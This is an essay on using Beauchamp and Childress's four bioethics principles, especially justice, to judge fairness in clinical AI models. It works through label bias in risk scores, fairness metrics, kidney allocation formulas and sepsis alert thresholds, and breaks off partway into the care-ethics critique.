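# The four principles of bioethics as a template for fairness in clinical AI

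## The four principles and the idea of a fair clinical model

Principlism analyses moral problems in medicine using four principles: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. None has fixed priority over the others. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp and the ethicist James Childress set out the approach in a 1979 textbook. Many codes of ethics for medical artificial intelligence (AI) now borrow its principles, and writers on the subject often present statistical tests of fairness as a way to measure whether a system meets the principle of justice.

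### Where the principles came from

Beauchamp briefly states each principle in the opening chapter of Ashcroft, Dawson and colleagues' *Principles of Health Care Ethics* (2007). Respect for autonomy requires us to respect the decisions of people who are able to make their own. Non-maleficence requires us not to harm others. Beneficence requires us to prevent harm, provide benefits, and balance benefits against risks and costs. Justice requires us to distribute benefits, risks and costs fairly.

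The list has two sources, and Beauchamp worked on both. The first to begin was a US government commission on research with human subjects, which Congress created in 1974 after a series of scandals. In the best known, government-sponsored researchers in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis and left the disease untreated long after an effective treatment had become generally available. Researchers already had codes of conduct, including the Nuremberg Code of 1947. But in the text that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes as *Read the Belmont Report*, the commissioners complained that the rules in these codes often failed to cover complex situations, sometimes conflicted, and were hard to interpret. They thought broader principles would give reviewers a basis for writing, criticising and interpreting the rules.

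The commission settled on three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (which included the duty not to harm) and justice. It tied respect for persons to informed consent, beneficence to the weighing of risks and benefits, and justice to the selection of research subjects. So justice in the Belmont Report was mainly about selecting people, which many medical risk scores also help to do. Beauchamp, as staff philosopher, was assigned to fill out the content of the three principles. The report came out in 1978, and the government printed it for public comment in April 1979.

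Meanwhile Beauchamp and Childress were writing a book that covered clinical care as well as research. Childress and Kahn write in *In Memoriam*, a tribute to Beauchamp, that most books in the new field were anthologies arranged by problem (euthanasia, abortion, the allocation of scarce resources) with little attention to theory or method. Doctors, lawyers, theologians and philosophers had no common way to argue. Beauchamp adds that traditional medical ethics concentrated on doing patients good and sparing them harm, and had neglected truthfulness, privacy and justice. The first edition of Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of biomedical ethics* (1979) offered "a systematic analysis of the moral principles that should apply to biomedicine".

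Beauchamp and Childress disagreed about moral theory. In the course they taught together, Beauchamp appeared as a rule utilitarian, who judges moral rules by their consequences, and Childress as a rule deontologist, who holds that some rules bind us for other reasons. According to Brendan Shea's *The "Four Principles" at 40* (2019), they argued in their book that both theories support the same four principles, so people can reason about a case without first settling which theory is right. This is a large part of the approach's appeal. In *Forty Years of the Four Principles* (2020), Matthew Shea counts himself among the approach's critics but still calls it probably the most popular framework in biomedical ethics.

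The principles must be general to have that breadth, and Beauchamp is explicit that nobody can simply deduce a practical judgement from them. Applying them takes two further steps, neither of which is mechanical. Specification means adding content to a principle until it gives guidance in a kind of case, and balancing means judging which principle weighs more when two conflict.

The ninth and current edition of Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (2026) appeared about a year after Beauchamp's death in February 2025. Its four central chapters still cover one principle each. No chapter or section heading mentions artificial intelligence.

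### What a clinical model does

A clinical model is a computer system that predicts, classifies or advises about a patient. These systems now range from simple risk scores to Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which questions a simulated patient and orders tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. The risk score is the better place to start because its parts are easy to see.

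A health system might use a score to help decide whom to offer a place in a care programme. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes the real programmes behind this example, which health systems call "high-risk care management". These programmes enrol patients with complex medical needs and give them a higher level of care than usual. Places are limited, so the score is meant to find the patients who would benefit most.

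The model first uses data from a patient's record, such as past diagnoses, prescriptions and bills, to predict a number, such as the patient's expected medical spending over the next year. The health system then chooses a threshold, the score above which a patient counts as high-risk. If the programme has 160 places, the threshold may simply be the score of the 160th patient on the list. Finally, a nurse or doctor decides whom to offer a place, going through the flagged patients and perhaps adding a patient who scored below the threshold. Patients may accept or refuse the offer.

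The right response to a complaint of unfairness depends on which of these steps it concerns. If a programme has 160 places for 200 people who need one, forty will go without however good the prediction is, and the remedy is more funding. If staff tend to pass over flagged patients who need an interpreter, the fault lies in the decision, and an audit of the scores alone would miss it.

Developers also make a less visible choice when they decide what the model should predict. They train it on past patients whose outcomes are on record, and the recorded outcome it learns to predict is called the label. Clinicians running a care programme want to know who needs care, but need is hard to determine from a database, whereas every hospital records what it billed. Developers have therefore often used spending as the label, on the reasonable-sounding assumption that sicker people cost more.

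Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used commercial tool of this kind and found that Black patients were less likely to get into the programme than white patients with the same level of need. The gap arose because the model used cost as its label. Black patients had less access to care, so they ran up smaller bills than equally sick white patients, and the model ranked them lower. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* mentions another possible reason for the smaller bills, distrust of the health system, which it traces partly to the Tuskegee study. If that is right, the scandal that helped produce the Belmont Report was still affecting who got care decades later.

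*Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Other hospitals may have smaller or larger gaps. The mechanism should generalise better than the figures, since it requires only a label that depends on access to care and two groups whose access differs.

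Better prediction would not have helped. Suppose two patients have equally severe heart failure and diabetes. One sees specialists regularly and will cost $12,000 next year. The other cannot get time off work, skips appointments and will cost $7,000. A model that predicts both costs exactly has made no error as measured by its label, but it ranks the second patient well below the first.

### Counting the errors

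To ask whether a model treats two groups fairly, auditors usually begin by counting its mistakes in each. Suppose that a clinic scores 1,000 patients and flags the top 160 for the programme. Suppose also that a careful review of every patient later establishes that 200 of the 1,000 really needed it. (The numbers are invented for the arithmetic.)

| | Needed the programme | Did not need it | Total |
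| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 120 (true positives) | 40 (false positives) | 160 |
| Not flagged | 80 (false negatives) | 760 (true negatives) | 840 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of people in need whom the model flags. The model flags 120 of the 200 people in need, so its true positive rate is 60%.

The false positive rate is the share of people not in need whom the model flags, which here is 40 of 800, or 5%.

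The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are in need. Here it is 120 true positives out of 160 people flagged, or 75%.

People easily confuse the true positive rate and the positive predictive value, which have the same numerator. A sick patient who wants to know how likely the clinic was to find people like her needs the true positive rate, while a nurse who wants to know what share of the flagged patients belong on the list needs the positive predictive value.

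All three figures depend on the threshold as well as on the model. Suppose the clinic gets funding for 320 places and lowers the threshold to fill them, and the longer list includes 176 of the 200 people in need and 144 people who are not in need. With the same model, the true positive rate rises to 88%, the false positive rate rises to 18%, and the positive predictive value falls to 55%. An audit that reports only these rates therefore reflects the clinic's budget as well as the model's predictions.

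Calibration is different in that it concerns the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. Suppose that the score is a probability of needing the programme. The model is calibrated if, among the patients who score 30%, about 30% turn out to need it, and likewise at every other score. As a fraction, for patients with a score of *s*:

(patients with score *s* who are in need) / (all patients with score *s*) = *s*

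When the score is a sum of money, the corresponding check is whether patients with a predicted cost of $10,000 cost $10,000 on average. A model can pass this check for the whole population while its predictions are too high for one group and too low for another, so auditors who care about fairness repeat the check for each group.

Equality on one of these measures does not bring equality on the others. Let the 1,000 patients in the table be group A, and add a group B, also of 1,000, in which only 100 people need the programme. Give the model exactly the same error rates in both: it flags 60% of those in need and 5% of those not in need. In group B that makes 60 true positives and 45 false positives, and so a positive predictive value of 60/105, about 57%, against 75% in group A. The gap comes entirely from the difference in how common the need is. With *p* for the share of a group that is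 in need, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate, the general relation is:

positive predictive value = (TPR × *p*) / (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*))

If the prevalence *p* differs between two groups, but each of the two error rates is the same in both groups and above zero, the positive predictive value must differ between the groups. Anyone who demands that a model treat groups equally must therefore say which quantity should be equal, and they can't derive that choice from arithmetic.

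A more awkward difficulty is that auditors often sort patients by the same label that the developers used to train the model. The invented clinic had a careful review to establish who was really in need, but real auditors seldom have one. If the label is high spending, the "true positive rate" becomes the share of high spenders whom the model flags. The patient with heart failure and small bills, whom the model does not flag, then counts as a true negative, and so as a success. A model could in principle show equal error rates and good calibration in every group while it missed such patients year after year.

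### From the principle to the tests

Two formal tests of fairness build on these ideas. Equal opportunity requires a model to have the same true positive rate in every group, meaning that it identifies the same share of the people who have the condition. Individual fairness requires a model to give similar outputs for people who are similar in ways relevant to the task. Both are clearly related to the principle of justice, since each defines when people count as alike and requires that they then be treated alike.

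The principle of justice has had critics inside medicine for decades. Care ethicists hold that moral judgement starts with attending and responding to particular people in relationships of dependence, and proponents of narrative medicine base clinical practice on skill in hearing, interpreting and acting on patients' stories. Both groups doubt that a rule applied to everyone alike can capture what a sick person is owed. They were arguing about doctors and nurses, and most did not consider algorithms. If fairness tests are modelled on the principle of justice, do these objections also apply to the tests?

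## What the principle of justice requires and how it is applied

Beauchamp and Childress write mainly about distributive justice, which concerns how a society shares benefits and burdens. Marciano Spica (2013), in *Justiça e ética biomédica*, points out that sharing becomes a problem only when something is scarce, since nobody would need a rule for sharing care if there were enough for everyone.

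### Who counts as equal

The principle of justice starts from a rule, usually traced to Aristotle, that equals should be treated equally and unequals unequally. This rule is called the formal principle of justice because it leaves open who counts as equal. A hospital that gave transplants only to left-handed patients would comply with it, as long as it treated all left-handed patients alike and all right-handed patients alike.

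We need a material principle of justice, which specifies the property by which to compare people, to rule that hospital out. Matti Häyry's *Roles of Justice in Bioethics* lists six from Beauchamp and Childress's 2001 edition. Under these principles, each person would receive an equal share, or a share according to need, effort, contribution, merit or free-market exchange.

Suppose that a care programme has one place left and several people want it. By need, the place goes to the sickest of them. By effort, it might go to the man who has kept every appointment, and by contribution to the retired nurse. By free-market exchange it goes to whoever pays most. One place has no equal shares, so the closest substitute is a lottery. (Merit is harder to apply, since it is unclear what would make one sick person a more deserving patient than another.)

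Beauchamp and Childress see no obstacle to accepting all six principles. Each states a prima facie obligation, meaning one that binds unless a weightier obligation conflicts with it, and its weight depends on the setting. Merit may be a good reason for awarding a research post but a bad one for awarding a hospital bed. They also allow that the list could be longer. It probably has to be, because high-risk care management programmes try to enrol the patients who would benefit most, and ability to benefit is not among the six. According to Spica, they think that uncertainty about which properties matter, and where, partly explains why health policy in many countries is a patchwork. Designers of fairness tests also have to choose which properties matter, because individual fairness depends on a similarity metric, a measure of distance between people, and someone has to decide what goes into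 it.

The Belmont Report had taken a similar approach to research. Yashar Saghai, in *Theorizing Justice in Health Research*, writes that the commissioners assumed any departure from an equal distribution needs a justification. They listed need, merit, effort and several other possible grounds without endorsing any as the single right one. Instead, they named criteria that researchers must not use to select subjects, such as social undesirability or the mere ease of recruiting prisoners and institutionalised patients. People often find it easier to agree that a criterion is unacceptable than to agree on the best one.

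### Undeserved disadvantages and the decent minimum

The fair-opportunity rule also works partly by excluding certain reasons for distributing social benefits. It holds that nobody should receive these benefits because of undeserved advantages or miss out on them because of undeserved disadvantages. Beauchamp and Childress draw here on the political philosopher John Rawls. People get their sex, race, parents' wealth and much of their health from a kind of lottery. They are not responsible for the result, so it should not determine what society gives them.

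The rule bans discrimination and also requires society to make up for some of the lottery's effects, which can mean spending unequally. In Spica's example, a school should spend more on poor children who struggle to learn to read than on better-off children who learn easily, so that both have the same opportunity. The philosopher Norman Daniels had applied the idea to medicine by treating illness and disability as undeserved restrictions on what people can do with their lives. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 7 Reading Goals*, an outline of the eighth edition's chapter on justice, calls this part of the rule the principle of redress and links it to discrimination by race, ethnicity, gender and social status.

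H. Tristram Engelhardt objected that the lottery creates no obligation to compensate the people who lose. Someone injured by a hurricane, for example, is unfortunate but has not been treated unfairly, because nobody is to blame. He argued that refusing to help may be heartless, but that this does not entitle the state to take other people's money to provide help. Beauchamp and Childress concede that efforts to even out the lottery have to stop somewhere, or the cost would cripple the state. But they deny that there is a sharp line between the unfair and the unfortunate, and they think that believing in one leads people to overlook real obligations. Their position seems more plausible than Engelhardt's to anyone who already accepts public health care. However, it leaves the fair-opportunity rule incomplete, since the rule requires a health system to reduce the disadvantages the lottery produces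 but does not specify by how much.

The right to a decent minimum of health care partly answers that question. Spica describes two arguments that Beauchamp and Childress give for this right. The first is that governments already owe people protection from crime and an education, and because ill health is a comparable threat, consistency requires that they owe people health care too. Engelhardt could reply that police protect people from each other, whereas most illness isn't caused by anyone. The second argument, based on the fair-opportunity rule, is that sick people have fewer opportunities through no fault of their own, and care restores some of those opportunities.

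The minimum covers basic needs and catastrophes. Patients pay for luxurious hospital rooms and cosmetic dentistry themselves, perhaps through private insurance. Beauchamp and Childress do not set the exact level of the minimum. On the egalitarian view they discuss, it depends on a society's resources and on public decisions about them. In the eighth edition they also discuss whether the right extends across borders and whether people can forfeit it by taking risks with their health.

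### No single theory of justice

Beauchamp and Childress review the main theories of justice and use what each gets right, but they find none sufficient and do not derive all this from any one of them. The 2001 edition, which Häyry examines, covers the four theories below, and the eighth edition adds two more recent ones.

| Theory | What decides who gets care | Beauchamp and Childress's reservation |
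| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | Whatever produces the most good overall | A right to care could vanish when social utility changes, and the sickest might go without |
| Libertarian | What people can buy, or insure against, with their own property | Many people cannot pay |
| Communitarian | The shared values and traditions of a community | Modern societies contain many communities with different values |
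| Egalitarian | Equal access to the goods that every rational person values | Nobody knows quite how much equality it would require in practice |

Commentators disagree about where Beauchamp and Childress stand on justice. Spica thinks they mostly side with the egalitarians. Häyry places them somewhere between Rawls and the libertarians, because they find the libertarian distinction between unfair and unfortunate inadequate for rationing but are unsure what Rawls would require in practice. Both readings fit their book, which combines a redistributive rule with a minimum of care and lets people buy more above it.

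### An example: who gets the kidney

In the late 1980s the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which manages the US transplant waiting list, ranked candidates for a kidney by points. The first version of the formula, from the surgeon Thomas Starzl, gave up to 12 points out of 48 for how closely the patient's tissue antigens matched the donor's, because a close match makes the graft more likely to survive. The other 36 points were for waiting time, urgency, logistics and antibodies that would make most donor kidneys unsuitable.

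Robert Veatch, in *Equality, Justice, and Rightness in Allocating Health Care*, calculated that the UNOS formula gave about one-quarter of its weight to medical utility and three-quarters to justice. Points for urgency, for example, don't improve the success rate, since urgent patients tend to do worse. Clinicians protested that UNOS was giving need too much weight, and the revised formula raised medical utility's share of the points to about two-thirds.

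Two invented patients show what such a change can do. Patient A is a perfect match and has not waited long. Patient B is a poor match, has waited for years, and has few other chances. For simplicity, the revised formula keeps the total at 48 and scales the two parts to two-thirds and one-third of that total.

| | Match points | Other points | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original formula: A | 12 of 12 | 10 of 36 | 22 |
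| Original formula: B | 4 of 12 | 20 of 36 | 24 |
| Revised formula: A | 32 of 32 | 4.4 of 16 | 36.4 |
| Revised formula: B | 10.7 of 32 | 8.9 of 16 | 19.6 |

Patient B gets the kidney under the original formula and patient A gets it under the revised one, though neither patient has changed. Veatch found the original weights fairly arbitrary too. In Starzl's worked example, the lowest-ranked patient would have moved to the top if antigen matching had counted half as much, urgency had counted twice as much, and waiting time had been scored in proportion to its length.

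Childress and Veatch agreed that justice is one principle among several but disagreed about what it includes. Childress wrote that medical utility may be a criterion of fairness, since a patient's need and the chance of a successful transplant both affect how much medical good a kidney will do. Veatch thought this was wrong because justice means giving people an opportunity for equal well-being, and so favours whoever is worst off. He argued that a formula favouring good matches sacrifices justice to efficiency, and that UNOS should not call such a formula fair even if using it is the right thing to do.

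Veatch also complained that Childress was diluting justice twice, by including utility in its definition and then balancing the result against utility again. If, for example, utility made up half of the definition of justice, and justice counted for half of the final decision, equality of well-being would count for only a quarter of the decision.

Childress had treated the chance of a good antigen match as roughly random. Veatch replied that Black and Hispanic patients were more likely to have antigens that were hard to match or could not be identified, and that women were more likely to have the troublesome antibodies. Beauchamp and Childress's own fair-opportunity rule seems to favour Veatch, because having unusual antigens is a clearly undeserved disadvantage.

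Veatch's alternative never allows utility to override justice, which invites the objection that one incurable patient could claim everything society has. He answers that justice does not require treatment that does no good, that patients may refuse care or give up their claims, and that if one person absorbed all the resources, other people would become the worst off. Promises and property rights further limit such claims. These replies work better for the extreme case than for the ordinary one, in which a kidney would help the worst-off candidate somewhat and another candidate much more. Unlike Childress, Veatch mostly cannot take that difference into account unless the worst-off candidate gives up their claim.

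Both formulas are long out of date, but the disagreement is still relevant. Two experts who accepted the principle of justice and wanted a single published formula for every candidate still ranked the candidates differently.

### Specification, balancing and coherence

Beauchamp and Childress expect such disagreements and offer methods for working on them. One is specification, an idea Beauchamp takes from the philosopher Henry Richardson. *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* explains it with the case of a doctor who also does research. She owes knowledge to future patients as a researcher and the best care to her present patients as a clinician. A hospital could specify these obligations by ruling that doctors may not use their own patients as research subjects. If that rule turned out to be too strict, because everyone would sometimes be better off with one doctor in both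 roles, the hospital could specify further by allowing both roles only if the doctor first tells the patients about them and any conflict of interest. This adds a new duty of disclosure. Beauchamp is willing to call the result an invention, as long as it remains faithful to the principles it develops.

Specification will not remove every conflict, because nobody can foresee every case. The remaining conflicts require balancing, which Beauchamp compares with the law, where judges must also use judgement. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues that specifying and balancing both depend on a view of what is good and bad for human beings, which principlism lacks. The kidney dispute partly supports this, because a committee needs some idea of what five extra years for one patient and a last chance for another are each worth before it can weigh them.

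Beauchamp and Childress judge a specification by its coherence with other moral norms and judgements. They use reflective equilibrium, a method due to Rawls, in which people start with the moral judgements they are most confident of, such as that racial discrimination is wrong, and look for principles and specifications that fit. When a principle clashes with a judgement, they revise one or the other until the whole set is coherent. A specification meets this test if it strengthens the support that the other surviving norms give each other.

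A coherence test's weak point is that the judgements it starts from may be prejudiced. Karen Hanson, in *Are Principles Ever Properly Ignored?*, replied to Beauchamp that if principles get their content from shared understandings, a prejudiced culture may find nothing wrong with its own conduct. The doctors in the Tuskegee study continued it for forty years, even though their profession had been committed to protecting patients for centuries. Hanson also mentions heart disease research that used only male subjects. Today's committees would catch the Tuskegee study at once because they start from the judgement that it was wrong. The test offers less protection against prejudices that most people have not yet noticed.

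In *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, Timothy Furlan considers a more general challenge, the thesis that no set of rules can fully capture what a good moral judge knows. If so, adding detail to the principle of justice will never remove the need for judgement. Beauchamp never claimed that it would, so he would probably not object.

### Six conditions and a sepsis alert

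Critics have long worried that "balancing" is a polite word for following one's intuition. Beauchamp and Childress therefore set six conditions that a person must meet before letting one norm override another:

1. There are good reasons for acting on the overriding norm rather than on the one that gives way.
2. The aim that justifies the infringement has a realistic prospect of success.
3. No morally preferable alternative is available.
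4. The infringement is the smallest that will achieve the aim.
5. The person deciding has minimised the bad effects of the infringement.
6. The person deciding has treated all affected parties impartially.

Take a hospital that has to set the threshold for a sepsis alert. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and early treatment matters. The model scores each patient, and staff get an alert when the score passes the threshold. Suppose that 1,000 patients pass through the wards each month and 50 of them develop sepsis. The hospital now uses the high threshold and is thinking of lowering it. (All the figures are invented.)

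| Threshold | Alerts | Septic patients caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 100 | 30 of 50 | 70 |
| Middle | 200 | 40 of 50 | 160 |
| Low | 320 | 42 of 50 | 278 |

Beneficence favours a lower alarm threshold because staff would treat more septic patients in time. Non-maleficence counts against it because some patients without sepsis would get unnecessary needle sticks and antibiotics, and nurses would leave other patients to answer the alarms.

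The condition about good reasons is easy to meet if earlier treatment saves lives, but wanting to look good in a league table would not meet it. It is less certain that lowering the threshold has a realistic prospect of success. If doctors already treat most of the extra cases before the alert sounds, or if nurses have learned to ignore it, the change achieves nothing, even if the numbers look good. The hospital should also look for morally preferable alternatives, such as measuring vital signs more often, which might catch the same patients with fewer false alarms.

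The requirement of the smallest infringement matters most here. Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches ten more septic patients but adds 90 false alarms, or nine per additional patient caught. Lowering it again, to the low threshold, catches two more but adds another 118 false alarms, or 59 per additional patient. If the hospital aims to catch four in five septic patients, the middle threshold is enough and the low one infringes more than necessary. But the hospital had to choose that aim first. A committee that aimed to catch every patient it could would choose the low threshold and could still claim to have met the requirement. To minimise the bad effects, the hospital can have the alert call a nurse to the bedside instead of ordering antibiotics automatically.

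The remaining question is whether the hospital has treated everyone impartially. Suppose that half of the 50 septic patients need an interpreter, and that the middle threshold catches 24 of the 25 who do not and 16 of the 25 who do. Staff record fewer symptoms for patients they cannot easily talk to, so the model has less information about them. The hospital has been impartial in the sense that it applies the same threshold to every patient and nobody set out to favour English speakers. But if impartiality means giving equal weight to everyone's interests, a committee that looked only at the total of 40 has not been impartial.

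The two senses can recommend opposite actions. A lower threshold for patients who need an interpreter would catch more of them, but it would treat two patients with the same score differently. Better access to interpreters would avoid that conflict, at a cost. Beauchamp and Childress's sixth condition requires the hospital to be impartial but does not settle which sense the hospital should use.

### Is this procedural impartiality?

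One could read their whole account of justice as procedural impartiality, which means applying the same justified rule to everyone, regardless of who they are or how they are related to the person deciding. Much of the text supports this reading. The formal principle requires consistency, and the sixth condition explicitly mentions impartiality. Beauchamp writes that principle-based theories emphasise impartial obligations, and he thinks impartial principles need to correct sympathy because we tend to judge people too favourably when we are close to them.

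Beauchamp and Childress also turn to procedures when people cannot agree on substantive questions. Beauchamp lists using a procedure, or deferring to someone with the authority to decide, among the ways to resolve a conflict of principles. He also says that bioethics needs procedural rules to establish who is eligible for scarce treatment. The level of the decent minimum depends partly on public decisions. Since Beauchamp and Childress do not think that any theory of justice has prevailed, we would expect them to rely on fair procedures somewhere.

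The fair-opportunity rule does not fit this reading. A hospital cannot follow the rule without regard to who people are, because it has to find out who is at a disadvantage and whether they deserve it. For example, the risk score that uses medical spending as its label ranks every patient by the same formula, and the developers had a reason for choosing that formula. Yet the score passes over patients because they had less access to care. If using the same formula for everyone were enough, there would be no grounds for objecting to this, whereas the fair-opportunity rule directly explains the objection.

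The decent minimum does not fit either, because treating patients consistently does not guarantee it. It entitles people to a certain level of care, and a patient who falls below that level has a grievance even if the hospital treats everyone else just as badly. Philosophers call this non-comparative justice, which means giving a person what they are due regardless of what others receive.

A defender of the procedural reading could argue that the spending formula is not a "justified" rule, so a hospital that uses it is not procedurally impartial. But this argument removes most of the reading's content, because the hospital then needs a separate account of which rules are justified, and the fair-opportunity rule is part of that account.

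Medicine has already tried relying on a procedure. In the 1960s and early 1970s, the Seattle Artificial Kidney Center had too few dialysis machines, so a carefully selected community committee decided who would get treatment. According to Häyry, scout leaders and Sunday school teachers tended to get places, while beatniks and women with bad reputations did not, because the committee's conservative middle-class members brought their own values into the decisions. The committee failed to be impartial, but it also had no agreed material principle requiring members to disregard churchgoing.

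The reading is about half right. It describes fairly well how Beauchamp and Childress want people to reason about justice, but it leaves out much of what they think people are owed. Beauchamp treats procedures as secondary, because when a procedure is the best way to resolve a conflict, it is because some principle supports it. Principlism does take the impartial standpoint that some critics attack, but critics who say it requires only that everyone be treated by the same rule overlook the fair-opportunity rule.

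### Guides to action or chapter headings?

K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert made the best-known objection to the principles in 1990. *AI Ethics beyond Principles* (Heuser, Steil and Salloch, 2025) quotes their claim that the principles are "merely names for a collection of sometimes superficially related matters for consideration". *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics* (Annoni, 2026) follows the argument into the book that Clouser and Gert later wrote with Charles Culver. They argue that a real ethical principle is shorthand for a theory. Someone unsure how to apply Mill's principle of utility can work out the answer from utilitarianism, but Beauchamp and Childress's principle of justice has no such theory behind it. On this view, the principles remind people of things to think about but don't help those who are unsure how to apply them.

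The three critics thought that justice was the worst case, a principle "functioning simply as a checklist of moral concerns". A doctor can act on "do no harm" more or less as it stands, and knows roughly what would break it, but to act on "be just" she must first choose between need, effort, contribution and other criteria. Saghai, who is not criticizing principlism in particular, also holds that principles of justice depend on theories of justice for their meaning.

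Beauchamp replied in 1994 that he and Childress had never expected principles alone to be enough, and had insisted since the first edition of their book that health care ethics also needs specific rules. He argued that the critics' rules look more helpful only because they are already more specific. He admitted that the principles serve partly to label and organise, but maintained that they also guide conduct and are often all people need when obligations do not conflict. He rejected the demand for a single unified theory, but granted that it was a reasonable request for further argument.

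In the eighth edition (2019), Beauchamp and Childress also conceded that before people interpret and specify the principles, "it is unreasonable to expect more than a classification scheme". But as Annoni explains their position, nobody starts with bare principles. People bring moral intuitions, shared social norms, the law and professional standards, and gradually make these fit together through reflective equilibrium.

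The two sides also argued about positive duties, which matter for the decent minimum. Gert and his colleagues held that morality requires us not to cause harm, but mostly just encourages us to relieve it. A general right to health care is hard to justify on that view. Beauchamp and Childress answered with a case that Gert himself had accepted, in which a child collapses in your arms and you have to help. The case shows that some duties to help exist, but it falls far short of establishing a duty to fund a health service. Most of the support for that duty has to come from the fair-opportunity rule.

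Annoni agrees with Beauchamp and Childress about positive duties, at least within medicine, because health professionals clearly take on duties to help as part of their role. The reply about bare principles only partly persuades Annoni, because it explains where the principles get their content but not why anyone should accept that content. A hospital's management could specify justice as institutional efficiency, and Annoni sees nothing in the method that would show this to be illegitimate. Beauchamp and Childress require people to specify and balance impartially, but never say whether they mean impartiality as Kant, Rawls or Gert understood it. The sepsis committee would face this gap. But Annoni goes too far in suggesting that the framework provides no way to criticise dominant interests. A specification that turns patients away because of undeserved disadvantages conflicts with the fair-opportunity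 rule, and a committee member could object to it on that ground.

In *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics*, Childress and Beauchamp (2021) answer two newer challenges to the foundations of their framework. Rosamond Rhodes holds that medical ethics is independent of ordinary morality and has sixteen duties of its own. Robert Baker denies that there is a common morality, a set of norms that all morally committed people share. If Baker were right, specification would have no agreed starting point. Childress and Beauchamp reply that both critics misunderstand the framework and that their alternatives have serious defects. They object, for instance, to Rhodes's claim that they treat professional morality as a mere extrapolation from common morality. They do not offer the unified theory that Clouser and Gert had asked for, and they had been saying for decades that they did not intend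 to.

Such a theory also probably would not have settled the kidney case. In Annoni's account, Gert's method is to describe an act using only its morally relevant features and then ask whether moral agents would want everyone to know that such acts are allowed. The act is strongly justified if all would, unjustified if none would, and morally controversial if they disagree. Childress and Veatch were both well informed and neither needed a kidney, yet they disagreed about how much weight to give a tissue match. Gert's method would presumably classify the choice of formula as controversial, so UNOS would still have had to pick the weights.

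## The objection from care ethics

Clouser and Gert argued that the principles are too vague to guide anyone. Care ethicists object to starting from principles, however precise, because they think a doctor who begins by asking which rule covers her patient may already have overlooked what matters most about him.

### Two ways of seeing a moral problem

The dispute began in psychology. Lawrence Kohlberg had described six stages of moral development, with reasoning from universal and impartial principles as the highest. According to Sharpe's *Justice and Care* (1992), he derived the stages from research on 72 boys. When he later compared the sexes, men tended to reach the fourth or fifth stage, while women tended to remain at the third, where people care most about relationships and trust. Kohlberg concluded that women were on the whole less mature in their moral reasoning, but the psychologist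 Carol Gilligan thought his scale was flawed.

In *In a Different Voice* (1982), Gilligan described two orientations. People with a justice orientation see separate individuals with competing claims and look for a principle to rank those claims. People with a care orientation see individuals who already depend on each other and ask how to respond to their needs. *The Ethics of Care* (Held, 2006) gives the example of a woman considering an abortion. One person might see a conflict between her rights and those of the fetus, while another might ask what having another child would mean for the children she already has and her relationship with them. Gilligan compared the two orientations to the ambiguous picture that people can see as a vase or as two faces, but not as both at once. Held remarks that this gives someone who has to act no advice on which orientation to adopt.

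Gilligan denied that the orientations correspond strictly to gender. She reported that both men and women could switch between them when asked, though women were more likely to favour care. The political scientist Joan Tronto went further in *Moral Boundaries* (1993), arguing that the association of care with women is inaccurate and politically unwise, since working-class people and people of colour also do a disproportionate amount of caring. The philosophical objection is that moral theorists have neglected something important, and it does not depend on which sex noticed the neglect more often.

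The philosopher Seyla Benhabib's *The Generalized and the Concrete Other* provides useful terms for the objection. A doctor can treat a patient as a generalized other, a rational agent with the same rights as every other rational agent, or as a concrete other, a person with her own history, attachments and needs. A doctor who takes the first standpoint may know all about the patient's life, but the patient has a claim on the doctor only because she is a person. Benhabib worried that this standpoint makes people lose sight of how others differ from them. A healthy forty-year-old doctor who asks what any rational agent would want from treatment will probably answer with what she would want herself.

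Benhabib still defended universal morality. She called her position "interactive universalism" and wanted people to work out shared norms in actual dialogue, where others can speak for themselves.

### Care as work

Tronto moved the discussion from feelings to activities. In the definition she wrote with Berenice Fisher, care includes everything people do to maintain, continue and repair their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. Edwards (2009), in *Three versions of an ethics of care*, finds this definition cumbersome. He also finds it puzzling, because Tronto excludes play, which surely helps people live well. Her division of care into four phases, each matched with a moral element, is more useful. The examples of failure below partly follow Edwards.

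| Phase of care | Element | How a hospital ward can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caring about: noticing a need | Attentiveness | A nurse walks past a patient in severe distress without noticing |
| Taking care of: accepting that one should meet the need, and working out how | Responsibility | Several people notice, and each assumes that a colleague will deal with it |
| Caregiving: doing the hands-on work | Competence | Managers put too few nurses on the shift for anyone to do the work properly |
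| Care receiving: the person's response to the care | Responsiveness | Nobody checks whether the patient feels better, or staff keep him more dependent than he needs to be |

Care ethics requires competence as well as warm feelings. Tronto's example is a school that orders a teacher with no mathematical training to teach mathematics, while the governors congratulate themselves on having provided the lessons. Responsiveness means that the patient helps judge the result. In *Creating Caring Institutions* (2010), Tronto's warning signs that an institution is caring badly include taking people's needs as given and excluding the recipients of care from judgements because they lack expertise.

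Tronto also thinks that when another person is in trouble, care ethicists assume they are already involved and ask how they can best help, whereas followers of traditional theories first ask what, if anything, they owe that person. This contrast is sharp for a passer-by but weaker in a hospital, because, as Edwards says, nurses clearly have responsibilities for their patients already.

### Carse's four charges

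The philosopher Alisa Carse brought the objection to teachers of bioethics. Carse (1991), in *The 'Voice of Care'*, makes four charges against the justice orientation. (The patients below are invented.)

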